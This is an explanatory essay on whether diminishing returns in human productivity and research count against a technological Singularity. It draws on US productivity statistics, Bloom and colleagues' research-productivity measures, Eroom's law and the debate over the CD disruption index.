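# Do diminishing returns in human productivity count against a technological Singularity?

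## What is the argument from diminishing returns?

A technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology grows at an accelerating pace and breaks with all earlier history. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that his colleague John von Neumann had discussed a similar idea. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the term in the 1980s and 1990s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership with a 2005 book that predicted a Singularity in 2045. In most versions, the cause is artificial intelligence (AI), with machines becoming good enough at research to improve machines.

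One long-standing objection to a Singularity draws more on economics than on computer science. Human effort, especially research effort, seems to produce less progress than it used to. Economists call this diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of input adds less output than the one before. If humanity has already reached that stage, the objection goes, the prospects for a Singularity are poor, because it needs growth that such returns do not slow. But very little follows from diminishing returns alone, because they don't determine how many more units of input will be added.

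The writer Gwern Branwen puts the objection more carefully in *Scientific stagnation*, a set of notes on his website. Computing power may grow exponentially while the remaining scientific and practical problems get harder at the same pace. The two would then cancel out, and the status quo would continue indefinitely. Branwen sees "a lot of force" in this argument and counts it among the most plausible reasons there might be no recognisable Singularity. But he also lists several things that diminishing returns do not imply, including an end to exponential growth.

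### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the argument needs more premises than its short form suggests:

1. A Singularity requires technological growth to accelerate, and to keep accelerating until it has transformed human life.
2. Technology grows because people put effort into it, above all research effort.
3. Each further unit of that effort yields less than the one before.
4. If each unit of effort yields less, growth cannot accelerate. **(The disputed step.)**
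5. Research by AI systems will follow the same pattern as research by people.
6. Therefore a Singularity is unlikely.

The claim that research yields less per unit of effort is not where most of the quarrel lies. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, describes it as the received view among social scientists for nearly all processes that generate ideas. The trouble comes in passing from there to "growth cannot accelerate". Research productivity is growth in technology divided by the research effort behind it, so by definition

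growth in technology = research productivity × research effort.

The growth rate of technology is the number of researchers multiplied by their average contribution, so growth can speed up even as that contribution falls. Suppose 100 researchers raise the level of technology by 2% a year, and a generation later 400 researchers raise it by 3% a year. Growth has sped up even though each researcher's contribution has fallen by more than 60%, from 0.02 to 0.0075 percentage points.

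So the argument also needs a claim about how fast the yield falls compared with how fast the effort grows. Some sceptics make such a claim. The AI researcher François Chollet, in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), argues that the difficulty of making an impact within a field rises exponentially, so an exponentially growing workforce of scientists achieves only linear progress. On his model, an AI that rewrites itself would stagnate unless it kept getting exponentially more computing resources. This premise is much stronger than diminishing returns alone, and if it is true, the disputed step follows. Branwen objects that nobody has filled in the numbers in the usual version of the argument. Difficulty may be growing exponentially, but resources may be too, and the two may grow at different rates.

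Even if human research never accelerates again, the premise about AI systems could be false, because AI research might still accelerate. Branwen makes a point of this kind when he observes that a healthy genius today is smart in much the same way as one 1,500 years ago. People do not redesign their own brains, but a machine that could redesign itself might begin a new curve of improvement instead of continuing the human one. That curve might flatten only after the world had become very different.

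### Three meanings of "plateau"

Discussions of this subject often refer to a plateau in science or productivity, and the word covers three quite different situations.

In the mildest of them, each unit of effort yields less. Branwen gives a rough example. World population grew from about 1.6 billion in 1900 to about 6 billion in 2000, a factor of 3.75. Suppose that the number of scientists grew only in proportion (it probably grew more), and that a scientist in 2000 was half as productive as one in 1900. Science would still have produced more than 1.8 times as much in 2000 as in 1900. Total output can therefore rise while output per scientist falls, so measuring only one would miss the change in the other.

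A plateau can also mean a lower growth rate. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while one that grows by 1% takes about 70. People living through that slowdown would have some reason to call it stagnation, but output would still be rising. The yearly increase may even be larger than before. For example, 3% growth adds 3 points a year to an output index of 100, but once the index has reached 400, 1% growth adds 4.

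Or the level itself may approach a ceiling. For example, an index might start at 100, never pass 200, and close half of the remaining gap each decade, reaching 150, 175, 187.5 and so on. Further effort would eventually achieve almost nothing. But the height of the ceiling matters as much as its existence. If the limit were 100,000, technology could improve almost a thousandfold, and most of that improvement could come very quickly, before the limit began to slow it.

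A falling yield therefore doesn't show that growth has slowed, and slower growth doesn't by itself show that a ceiling is near. Much of the disagreement about diminishing returns comes from confusing these three claims.

Such claims also rest on different statistics. *Labour productivity* is output per hour worked. It rises when workers get more machines as well as when somebody invents a better one, so economists also calculate *total factor productivity* (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. To find its growth, they usually subtract the growth of each input, weighted by its share of income, from the growth of output. If output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 4% and hours worked by 1%, and capital earns a third of all income, labour productivity grows by about 2%. The growth in inputs contributes (4% × 1/3) + (1% × 2/3) = 2% to output growth,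 so TFP grows by the remaining 1%. Economists often read TFP as the level of technology, though it also includes measurement errors and anything else the calculation omits.

Research productivity is the growth rate of total factor productivity (TFP) divided by the number of researchers. If TFP keeps growing by 1% a year while the number of researchers doubles, research productivity halves even though TFP growth has not slowed.

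### What counts as accelerating growth

The following table shows four invented quantities. All of them start at 1 and reach 2 after eight years.

| Shape of growth | Year 0 | Year 8 | Year 12 | Year 15 | Year 16 | Year 32 | Year 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| S-shaped, with a ceiling at 10 | 1 | 2 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 9.9 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
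| Hyperbolic | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | infinite | – | – |

Linear growth adds the same amount each year, so every doubling takes longer than the last (eight years, then sixteen, then thirty-two). Exponential growth adds the same percentage each year, so every doubling takes the same time, such as eight years. An S-curve starts out nearly exponential, then levels off at a ceiling. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before (eight years, four, two, one), and infinitely many doublings fit into sixteen years.

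The S-curve and the exponential are still hard to tell apart in year 16, which is a problem for anyone who extrapolates. Thorstad illustrates this with world population, which grew exponentially or even hyperbolically for much of the twentieth century. A 1960 model by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended the hyperbola to an infinite population in 2026. Thorstad cites a 2019 United Nations projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

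Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms, since the yearly additions keep getting bigger, but not in relative terms, since the percentage stays the same. Thorstad applies this distinction to machine intelligence, assuming for the sake of argument that it can be measured on a numerical scale. A thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years at 2% growth a year, or twenty years if intelligence doubled every two years. In a hyperbolic model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting value within 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18 months.

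In a January 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten argues that exponential growth need not lead to a Singularity. A savings account at 1% interest grows exponentially, and nobody expects it to explode. Computing power grew by about 60% a year for decades, roughly ten-billion-fold in all. Felten judges that even this did not fundamentally change human existence, because people want computing mainly as a means to other things, such as health, that improve far more slowly.

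Exponential growth therefore does not guarantee a Singularity, but it is not clearly too slow for one either. The outcome depends on the growth rate and on what is growing. No physical quantity will reach infinity, so a model that predicts an infinite value must stop being accurate at some earlier date. A Singularity in the sense of a historical break requires only a long enough period of very fast growth before that date.

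### Extrapolation and feedback

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good gave the best-known reason to expect such a stretch. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

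Thorstad makes this testable. Following Amnon Eden and colleagues, he takes any singularity hypothesis to name a quantity, claim that it will undergo accelerated growth, and claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In the version he attacks, the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, which grows as the agents improve themselves. He also insists that the growth must be sustained, because the discontinuity that advocates have in mind is enormous. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

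The argument from diminishing returns relies mostly on evidence about output per worker, TFP or discoveries per scientist. None of these measures machine intelligence, which could keep rising while they flatten. The evidence therefore bears on Good's claim only with a further assumption about how these measures relate to machine intelligence.

How much the argument from diminishing returns matters depends on why a person expects a Singularity. Some people extrapolate from past trends. Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, a sceptical article for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, reduces their reasoning to a single step of assuming that technology grows exponentially and following the curve until it reaches a Singularity. Kurzweil's forecasts rest largely on trends of this sort. A lower growth rate in the relevant series would severely damage an extrapolator's case, because the trend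 was the evidence. A falling yield per researcher does less damage as long as the trend holds, but it is still a worry, because somebody has to keep paying for more and more researchers to sustain the trend.

Good's reasoning rests on a feedback mechanism in which better machines do better research, which makes better machines. This mechanism does not depend on the trend. It might still work even if human productivity growth had been flat for a century, because the machines would supply a kind of research effort that is absent from the historical record. Slow growth among humans may reflect a slowly growing supply of human researchers.

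The falling yield is the more serious problem. If each improvement to a machine is harder to find than the last, the research ability gained in one round of self-improvement may not make up for the extra difficulty of the next. Felten objects to Good's "unquestionably" on these grounds. If a large gain in a machine's intelligence brought only a small gain in its skill at designing machines, machines would improve themselves without any explosion. He places the burden of proof on those who think machine design works otherwise. That seems a fair reply to "unquestionably", but it doesn't show that an explosion won't happen. Whether one happens depends on how fast the problems get harder and how much research ability each solution adds, and neither Good nor Felten measured these rates.

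## Has productivity growth levelled off?

People who raise diminishing returns against a Singularity often start with the whole economy, because its productivity growth has slowed. In the United States, output per hour grew much faster in the middle of the twentieth century than it has in most periods since. It has still kept rising, and an hour of American work now produces far more than it did in 1970.

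### The American record since 1870

The economist Robert Gordon compiled the best-known long productivity series for *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco keeps its own figures for recent decades, and *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) breaks them down by period.

| Period | Output per hour, growth per year | TFP, growth per year | Series |
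|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1920 | 1.8% | 0.5% (from 1890) | Gordon, whole economy |
| 1920–1970 | 2.8% | 1.9% | Gordon, whole economy |
| 1970–2014 | 1.6% | about 0.6% | Gordon, whole economy |
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% | 2.0% | Li, business sector |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% | Li, business sector |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% | Li, business sector |

Li's series leaves out government, nonprofit institutions and households. Growth in the business sector alone is usually somewhat higher, so rates from the two series are not directly comparable.

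In Gordon's figures, 1920 to 1970 is the unusual period. Growth in output per hour was only a little slower after 1970 than before 1920, and TFP growth was slightly faster. Output per hour doubled in about 25 years at the 1920–1970 rate, and takes about 44 years to double at the post-1970 rate.

Productivity growth also slowed twice. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official figures, dates the first slowdown from the early 1970s to 1995 (BLS 2009). Growth then recovered for about a decade as businesses took up computers and the internet, and fell again from around 2005. So a single smooth curve levelling off towards a ceiling fits the record poorly.

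The level of productivity has not plateaued. *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a table from FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service, shows the index of output per hour rising from 55 in 1987 to 100 in 2017, an increase of more than 80%. Even from 2007 to 2019, when growth was a weak 1.5% a year, output per hour rose by almost a fifth.

Productivity growth also slowed in other rich countries, from a higher peak. Antonin Bergeaud, Gilbert Cette and Rémy Lecat compared 13 advanced economies from 1890 to 2012 and found one big wave of productivity growth, which reached the United States between the world wars and most of the others after 1945. Western Europe and Japan grew faster than the United States in the postwar decades, partly because they could copy methods that American firms already used, but they had less left to copy as they caught up. In Britain, output per hour grew by roughly 2%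 a year before the 2008 financial crisis and by roughly 0.5% a year in the decade after it. Because so many countries slowed, American politics or schools can explain only part of the slowdown.

### The stagnation case

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that the United States had long relied on "low-hanging fruit". In his account, it had free land, a stock of technological breakthroughs that were mostly made by 1940 and that firms spent decades improving, and many bright children with so little schooling that sending them to high school brought large gains. The share of young Americans who finished high school rose from about 6% in 1900 to about 60% by 1960, and a rise of that size can't be repeated.

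Cowen's main evidence was that the median American family's income, adjusted for inflation, more than doubled between 1947 and 1973 but rose by only about a fifth over the next three decades. This is limited evidence about technology, because median income can also stall when a growing share of the gains goes to the rich. Productivity is a better measure, and its growth slowed less. Cowen also expected the stagnation to end, and wrote in his book's subtitle that America "will (eventually) feel better".

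Gordon is more pessimistic and draws on much more history. He argues that a cluster of inventions from the late nineteenth century, including electric light and power, the internal combustion engine and running water, changed nearly every part of daily life, and that many of these changes, such as freeing households from carrying water, could happen only once. Travel sped up from the horse to the jet airliner in under a century and has hardly sped up since. He thinks computers lifted productivity growth for only about ten years because they transformed a narrower part of life (entertainment, communication and information). He also expects several "headwinds", such as an ageing population and the levelling-off of education, to slow growth, and forecasts that output per hour will grow by 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040.

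Gordon's historical claim is hard to dispute. His forecast is easier to dispute, because it requires that no future invention will have effects as broad as electricity's. Around 2015, he judged that the robots, driverless cars and AI of the time would bring gradual gains at best. That judgement covered only those technologies, and his list of changes that can happen only once is not evidence about changes that have not happened yet.

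### Mismeasurement and the shift to services

Some economists doubt that growth slowed as much as the statistics indicate. GDP, the usual measure of an economy's output, values goods at the price people pay, so a free search engine adds to it mostly through the advertising it carries. The missing value may be large. When Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019) asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up all search engines for a year, the median answer was about $17,500.

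Mismeasurement could explain a slowdown, though, only if the statistics had started missing more than they used to. Chad Syverson (2017) tested this in several ways in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*. He calculated that the US economy would have produced about $3 trillion more a year by 2015 if productivity growth had not dropped after 2004, and found that existing estimates of the unpriced benefits of the internet fell far short of that sum. He also found that the size of the slowdown in different countries was unrelated to how much digital technology they made or used. If uncounted digital goods were the cause, the slowdown should have looked worst in the countries that made and used the most.

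GDP has never included the sum that people would demand for giving something up, such as the $17,500 figure for search engines. Multiplied by some 250 million American adults, that figure comes to more than $4 trillion, which seems to reopen the question. But a statistician who added it to GDP would have to add similar sums for running water and antibiotics, and measured growth in the mid-century boom would then rise too, perhaps by more. Gordon emphasizes this point.

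David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf (2016) looked at a narrower error, the failure of official price indexes to keep up with improvements in computers and software. They found that the error was real but had existed before the slowdown began. Because American factories made more of this equipment between 1995 and 2004 than afterwards, correcting the prices raises growth more in those years than in later ones, which makes the slowdown slightly larger. So mismeasurement probably hides a good deal of human benefit but doesn't explain why growth fell.

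A second explanation is that the figures are right, but part of the slowdown comes from a shift in what people buy. The economist William Baumol pointed out in the 1960s that productivity rises easily in manufacturing and slowly in work such as teaching or nursing, where the worker's time is much of the product. Suppose that productivity grows by 3% a year in goods and 1% in services. If spending is split evenly between them, the average is 2%. If services grow to 80% of spending, the average drops to 1.4%, although neither sector has slowed.

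William Nordhaus (2008) tested this on American industries from 1948 to 2001 and found that such shifts had lowered overall productivity growth, though the effect seems too small to explain the whole slowdown. In *Fully Grown* (2020), Dietrich Vollrath sought to explain why yearly growth in American GDP per person fell by about 1.25 percentage points between the late twentieth century and the early twenty-first. He attributed about 0.2 points to the move into services and about 0.8 to slower growth in the amount and skill of labour per person, as families shrank, the population aged and schooling levelled off. Growth per person is a broader measure than growth per hour, so the split would differ for productivity alone. But much of what Vollrath describes has little to do with technology becoming harder to improve.

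### Slow adoption and the J-curve

In 1987 Robert Solow, whose work underlies the usual calculation of TFP, wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Economists called this the productivity paradox. Paul David answered it three years later with the history of the electric motor. In 1900, about two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took about two more decades to reach half. The large productivity gains came only when owners stopped using one big motor to turn the old shafts and belts, and rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor.

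Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson modelled this in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Their model covers general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use but which pay off fully only after firms reorganise around them. Reorganising takes labour and money, but the national accounts record little of what it creates.

Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. The firm moves ten of them to redesigning the work around a new machine, and output drops to 90. Measured productivity falls by 10%, even if the redesign is worth the time spent on it. Later all 100 workers return to production, and the redesign lets them make 115 units. Measured productivity then rises by 28%, from 90 to 115, although the real gain over the starting point is 15%. On a graph, the dip and later climb form a rough J.

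The three economists estimated the hidden investment that had accompanied research spending, software and computer hardware. Including it put American TFP 15.9% above the official measure at the end of 2017. That is a large correction to the level of TFP, but it raises growth only modestly. If the gap had built up over forty years, it would add less than 0.4 percentage points a year, leaving TFP growth still well below its 1920 to 1970 rate.

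A weakness of the J-curve as an argument against the stagnation case is that it predicts low productivity growth in the early years of a great technology, which is also what a disappointing technology would produce. Only a later rise in growth can distinguish the two. Growth did rise with electricity, and by Gordon's figures TFP growth went from 0.5% a year before 1920 to 1.9% after it.

### The pickup since 2023

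American productivity has lately grown faster, and some people think AI is contributing. On 5 November 2026 BLS reported that output per hour in the nonfarm business sector grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter. Economists had expected 2.8%, according to Mutikani's (2026) Reuters report, *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*. Growth over the four quarters was 2.1% (BLS, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025*). Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019, according to the news agency ANI (2026). Compounded over almost seven years, that difference makes output per hour about 5% higher than it would have been at the old rate.

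Productivity growth has risen to 2.2% a year, which an American economist in the 1960s would have found disappointing but which is close to the postwar average. The August release of BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives the rate since 1947 as 2.1% a year.

Growth in a single quarter is very weak evidence of a trend. The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026), a Reuters story from January, described growth of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025 as "likely fuelled" by spending on AI. BLS later raised that figure to 5.2%, but growth dropped to 1.6% in the next quarter and 0.8% in the one after.

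Revisions to productivity growth can be as large as the changes people are trying to explain. BLS first put growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4% and now puts it at 2.1%. In March 2026 it raised the average since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%, mainly because it had lowered its count of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 while leaving its estimate of output for those quarters unchanged. The latest figure, 3.6%, may also be revised. Almost three weeks after publishing it, the government revised its estimate of GDP growth in the same quarter to 4.3% (Revell 2026, *US economy grew at a solid pace in third quarter*).

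Li's breakdown suggests caution in crediting the pickup to AI. Of the 2.5% yearly growth in output per hour since 2023, 1.3 points came from more capital per worker and from using workers and equipment more intensively, nearly double the earlier contribution. TFP growth rose only from 0.5% to 0.7%. Growth in the official TFP series, which is not corrected for how hard firms run their equipment, slowed from 1.6% in 2023 and 1.5% in 2024 (FRED) to 0.8% in 2025 (BLS, *Total factor productivity, 2025*, 2026).

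Li also checked whether the industries that use AI most had driven the change. Professional services, one of the heaviest users, added more to national productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 than before the pandemic. But information, finance and education, where adoption is also high, did not. If AI were already the main cause, the pattern should be more consistent, though two years is a short time to look for one.

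None of this rules out AI raising productivity growth. A data centre counts as capital, so the AI boom can raise output per hour through investment before it affects TFP, and because of the J-curve, measured productivity would miss some of the early gains. Estimates of AI's eventual contribution differ widely. The Canadian bank BMO reports that most private-sector economists expect generative AI to add 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points to labour productivity growth. Researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, estimated 1.8 points a year in November 2025 and cut this to between 1.0 and 1.2 early in 2026. BMO notes that Anthropic has an interest in high estimates. In the speech *The AI Moment?*, San Francisco Fed president Daly (2026) says only that the effect of AI on productivity growth "remains uncertain".

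A lasting acceleration may be hard to recognise when it begins. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that divides the past into periods of high and low growth to estimate which kind the economy is in now. With data to the end of 2025, the estimated probability of a high-growth period was 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on TFP. The model's estimates are also uncertain when it is given only data up to 1997, even though the late-1990s boom was by then under way. The resemblance is encouraging for optimists, but it doesn't show that another boom has begun.

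Extrapolating from long periods has failed as badly as extrapolating from short ones. In 1920, extending the previous thirty years of Gordon's TFP figures would have given a forecast of 0.5% a year, but growth over the next fifty years was almost four times that. Forecasts that extended the trend from 1970 or 2004 would have been too high. Gordon's forecast of 1.2% a year looks low so far. The official figure since late 2019 is 2.2%, well above his forecast even after allowing for the official figure's narrower coverage, though the forecast still has fourteen years to run.

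## Does research yield less for the same effort?

American total factor productivity grows more slowly than it did in the middle of the twentieth century, although the research effort behind it is many times larger. Growth figures alone don't show how much more research each percentage point now takes. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combines growth and effort in a single measure. Much of the later debate about diminishing returns in research starts from its numbers.

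### How to measure research productivity

Bloom and colleagues first express research output as a growth rate. For the whole economy, they use TFP growth, averaged over each decade. For computer chips, they use growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern called Moore's law.

Then they measure effort by dividing research spending by the average income of men with a university degree. This gives the number of graduates the money could have hired, or the "effective number of researchers". Suppose an industry spends $1 billion on research when a graduate earns $50,000, and $4 billion a generation later when a graduate earns $100,000. Its effort has doubled, from 20,000 researchers to 40,000, although its spending has quadrupled. The method also gives less weight to less able researchers, as long as they earn less.

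Finally, they divide the growth rate by the effort to get research productivity.

Bloom and colleagues designed the calculation to test an assumption in many theories of growth, that a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate. If that were true, research productivity would stay the same, and an industry that doubled its researchers would double its growth rate. This is a demanding standard, and they acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways have been a more accurate title for their paper.

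### How far it has fallen

Research productivity fell in every area that the four economists examined. The figures below come from the 2017 working paper.

| Area | Period | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930s to 2000–2014 | 41-fold (5.1% a year) |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold (6.8% a year) |
| Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | about 1970–2010 | about 5% a year |
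| Deaths from cancer and heart disease | about 1970–2010 | about 5% a year |
| Individual firms | 1980s to 2010s | about 10% a year on average |

Transistor counts grew at a steady rate throughout the period, so the 18-fold fall in research productivity for chips comes entirely from an 18-fold rise in research effort. Rising effort also explains most of the fall for the whole economy. Effort there rose 23-fold, and slower TFP growth accounts for the remaining factor of less than two. Technology continued to improve because people added more researchers.

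The economists found that research productivity fell both in the economy as a whole and for individual products such as crops and chips. They looked at both because either alone could mislead. Research might get harder within each industry while new industries appear fast enough to keep productivity steady across the economy. Or productivity might fall across the economy only because the growing research workforce is spread over more products, while the researchers working on each product are as productive as ever. Research productivity also fell in more than 85% of the firms sampled.

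The size of the fall depends on which spending is counted. For chips, Bloom and colleagues estimate a fall of 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how they treat firms that also make other things. With Intel alone the fall is 347-fold, which prompted a question on the blog Nintil about whether some companies had become worse at research while ideas were no harder to find. But in 1971 Intel was only three years old and did 0.4% of the industry's research, so the figure mostly reflects the growth of one company. The 18-fold estimate covers 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers.

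### Objections to the measure

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, accepts the arithmetic but questions the use of percentage growth as the standard. The result depends heavily on that choice. From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, a roughly three-million-fold rise. The average researcher therefore added over 100,000 times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971, but contributed one eighteenth as much percentage growth. "Ideas are getting harder to find" describes the fall in percentage growth per researcher and somewhat obscures the rise in transistors added. For a Singularity, though, percentage growth is the better standard, because accelerating growth in the strict sense means a rising percentage rate.

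The early figures for effort may also be too low. In the 1930s many people invented things in workshops or on factory floors, and much of their time never appeared in a research budget. If record-keeping later improved, some of the apparent rise in effort is only better counting. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this kind of error and tried to limit it for chips by including firms that have since disappeared. For the whole economy they use a broad category of investment that also includes films, books and music, so the 41-fold figure for the economy is much rougher than the 18-fold figure for chips.

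They also assume that twice as many researchers should produce twice as much growth. Some researchers duplicate each other's work, which may explain part of the measured fall in productivity. The economists respond that productivity still falls after a severe correction for this. If only the square root of research effort counted, the 18-fold increase in chip research would amount to about a fourfold increase, and research productivity in chips would have fallen about fourfold.

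These objections cast doubt on the exact multiples, but none of them eliminates the decline. The multiples matter because estimates of the returns to research depend on them, and those returns determine whether AI research could accelerate.

### Drugs and great discoveries

Drug development offers a simpler measure, the number of new medicines that regulators approve per dollar of research. Jack Scannell and three colleagues found in 2012 that American approvals per billion dollars, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall in all. They called this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

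Some of their explanations concern the difficulty of the problem, since a new drug has to improve on all the earlier ones, many of which are now cheap generics. Others concern institutions, such as regulators that demand more evidence of safety than they did in 1950 and companies that got into the habit of adding staff and money without much regard for the return. Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported in 2020 that the decline had stopped around 2010, partly because companies had better genetic evidence about which biological targets to pursue. A long decline in research productivity can therefore end, though approvals per dollar remained far below their 1950s level.

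Older studies tried to count important discoveries directly. For *Human Accomplishment* (2003), Charles Murray compiled significant people and events in the arts and sciences up to 1950, judging significance by how much space reference works gave them. He found that the rate of accomplishment, relative to population, had declined since the nineteenth century. Jonathan Huebner (2005) took about 7,200 events from a history of science and technology and divided them by world population. The resulting rate of innovation peaked in 1873, and he projected that it would return to its Dark Ages level by 2024.

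These counts are weak evidence. World population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so even if the number of great inventions per year had stayed constant, the rate per head would have fallen by more than three quarters. Most of the added people had little chance to do research, which makes population a poor measure of effort. Reference books also tend to undercount the latest decades, because space is limited and it takes time to see which recent work matters. Discoveries have no natural unit either, so the steam engine may get one entry and the computer another, however many separate advances each contains. The futurist John Smart objected to Huebner that much modern innovation happens inside machines, where compilers of such lists are unlikely to notice it.

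### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that the average paper or patent had become much less "disruptive" over several decades. They also found that the number of highly disruptive papers per year was roughly constant. The average fell because the number of other papers had grown enormously. Axios' *What's slowing down disruptive science* (2023) instead reported that discoveries which push science in new directions "are happening less often".

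Their measure, the CD index, depends on what later authors cite. For any given paper, it uses the works from the next five years that cite the paper itself or something in its reference list. F is the number that cite only the paper, B the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R the number that cite only the references. Then

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

If F is 6 and B and R are both 2, the score is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. The reasoning is that a paper has made its sources unnecessary when later authors cite it without them. Scores run from −1 to 1. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R must be zero, and the paper scores 1 as soon as anybody cites it.

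Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) based their critique, *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, on these cases. A bug in plotting software had dropped almost a million papers with a score of 1 from a graph in the 2023 study, although the averages included them. In a similar open database, 97% of the papers with a score of 1 had no recorded references. The critics looked up 100 of these and found that the database had missed references in 93. As records improve, such gaps become rarer, and the average score falls even if science stays the same. When the critics removed everything with a score of 1, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

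That test is too harsh on its own, because it also excludes papers whose score of 1 is correct. A fairer correction keeps all the papers and adjusts statistically for missing references. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, applied the critics' version of this correction to their original data and found that the score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. That fall is not trivial, since by their figures the average paper scores 0.040 and the average Nobel-winning paper 0.131. They also pointed out that the critics' open database included editorials, obituaries and Dr. Seuss books, which really have no references. Of the 100 papers the critics had looked up, 48 were also in the original database, which recorded the references properly for 45 of them.

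The 2023 study reported a drop of 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences, so the corrected fall is less than a quarter of either. The comparison is rough because the corrected figure also adjusts for other changes in citation habits. But it suggests that the average did fall, and that the original graphs greatly exaggerated the change.

The dispute continues. *Nature* published the critique and a reply from Park and colleagues on 12 August 2026. *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* cited the critique as evidence that most of the decline had been illusory, while INSEAD, the business school where Park works, announced that the reply had refuted it.

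Park and colleagues also cite nearly 100 studies that found declining disruptiveness, but that count overstates the evidence. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of this literature, includes a paper that links slower population growth to the founding of fewer firms, which is evidence about business turnover but not much evidence about science. Another paper found that a growing share of publications came from questionable journals, and that these had lower disruptiveness scores. More weak papers can lower the average even if the number of good papers doesn't fall. A more informative study of 1.5 million preprints in 175 fields found that disruption was highest when a field was new and declined as it matured. Each field should show this pattern if researchers make the easy discoveries first, but science as a whole need not decline as long as enough new fields appear.

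Other critics object to the index itself. When authors cite more works than they used to, R tends to grow and push scores towards zero. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) found that dropping R from the formula changes the trend. Park and colleagues also dropped R, using a different database, and still found a decline. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) rejects the measure altogether, arguing that nobody has made clear what "disruption" means. It also cites evidence that the scores do not correlate with researchers' judgements of their own work.

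Even a perfect index of disruption would be indirect evidence about diminishing returns, because it measures how later authors cite a paper, not how much effort the paper took or how much it improved technology. The evidence on chips and crops is a better guide to both.

### Why research productivity has fallen

Researchers have proposed that research yields less for the same effort because of the problems themselves, human lifespans or talent, or markets. A cause in the problems themselves would slow any researcher, including a machine, while one in human lifespans or talent might not slow a machine.

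The simplest explanation is that people make the easy discoveries first. J. J. Thomson found the electron in 1897 with glass tubes that fitted on a laboratory bench. Finding the Higgs boson in 2012 took thousands of physicists and a 27-kilometre accelerator. A cleverer physicist might have designed a cheaper experiment, but it would still have needed very high energies. Economists call this effect fishing-out, and it comes from the problems rather than the researchers. Bloom and colleagues suggest that it explains why research productivity fell so quickly in chips, where a huge expansion of research used up the easier improvements sooner. Chips also advanced very fast, and their density doubled about five times for each halving of research productivity.

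In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones proposed a different cause, the burden of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, new researchers have to learn more before they can add to it. They can respond by studying for longer, specialising more narrowly, or working in larger teams. Jones found all three among American inventors. Their age at first patent, for example, rose by about 0.6 years per decade.

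The later start can explain only a little of the decline. At that rate, inventors start about two and a half years later after four decades, which takes some 7% off a 35-year career. The loss from narrow specialisation could be much larger, since a team has to coordinate knowledge that one person used to hold, but it is hard to measure. The burden of knowledge falls mostly on human researchers. The amount to be learned depends on the subject, but human biology is the reason every new person has to be taught it again over decades, whereas a computer program that has learned a subject can be copied.

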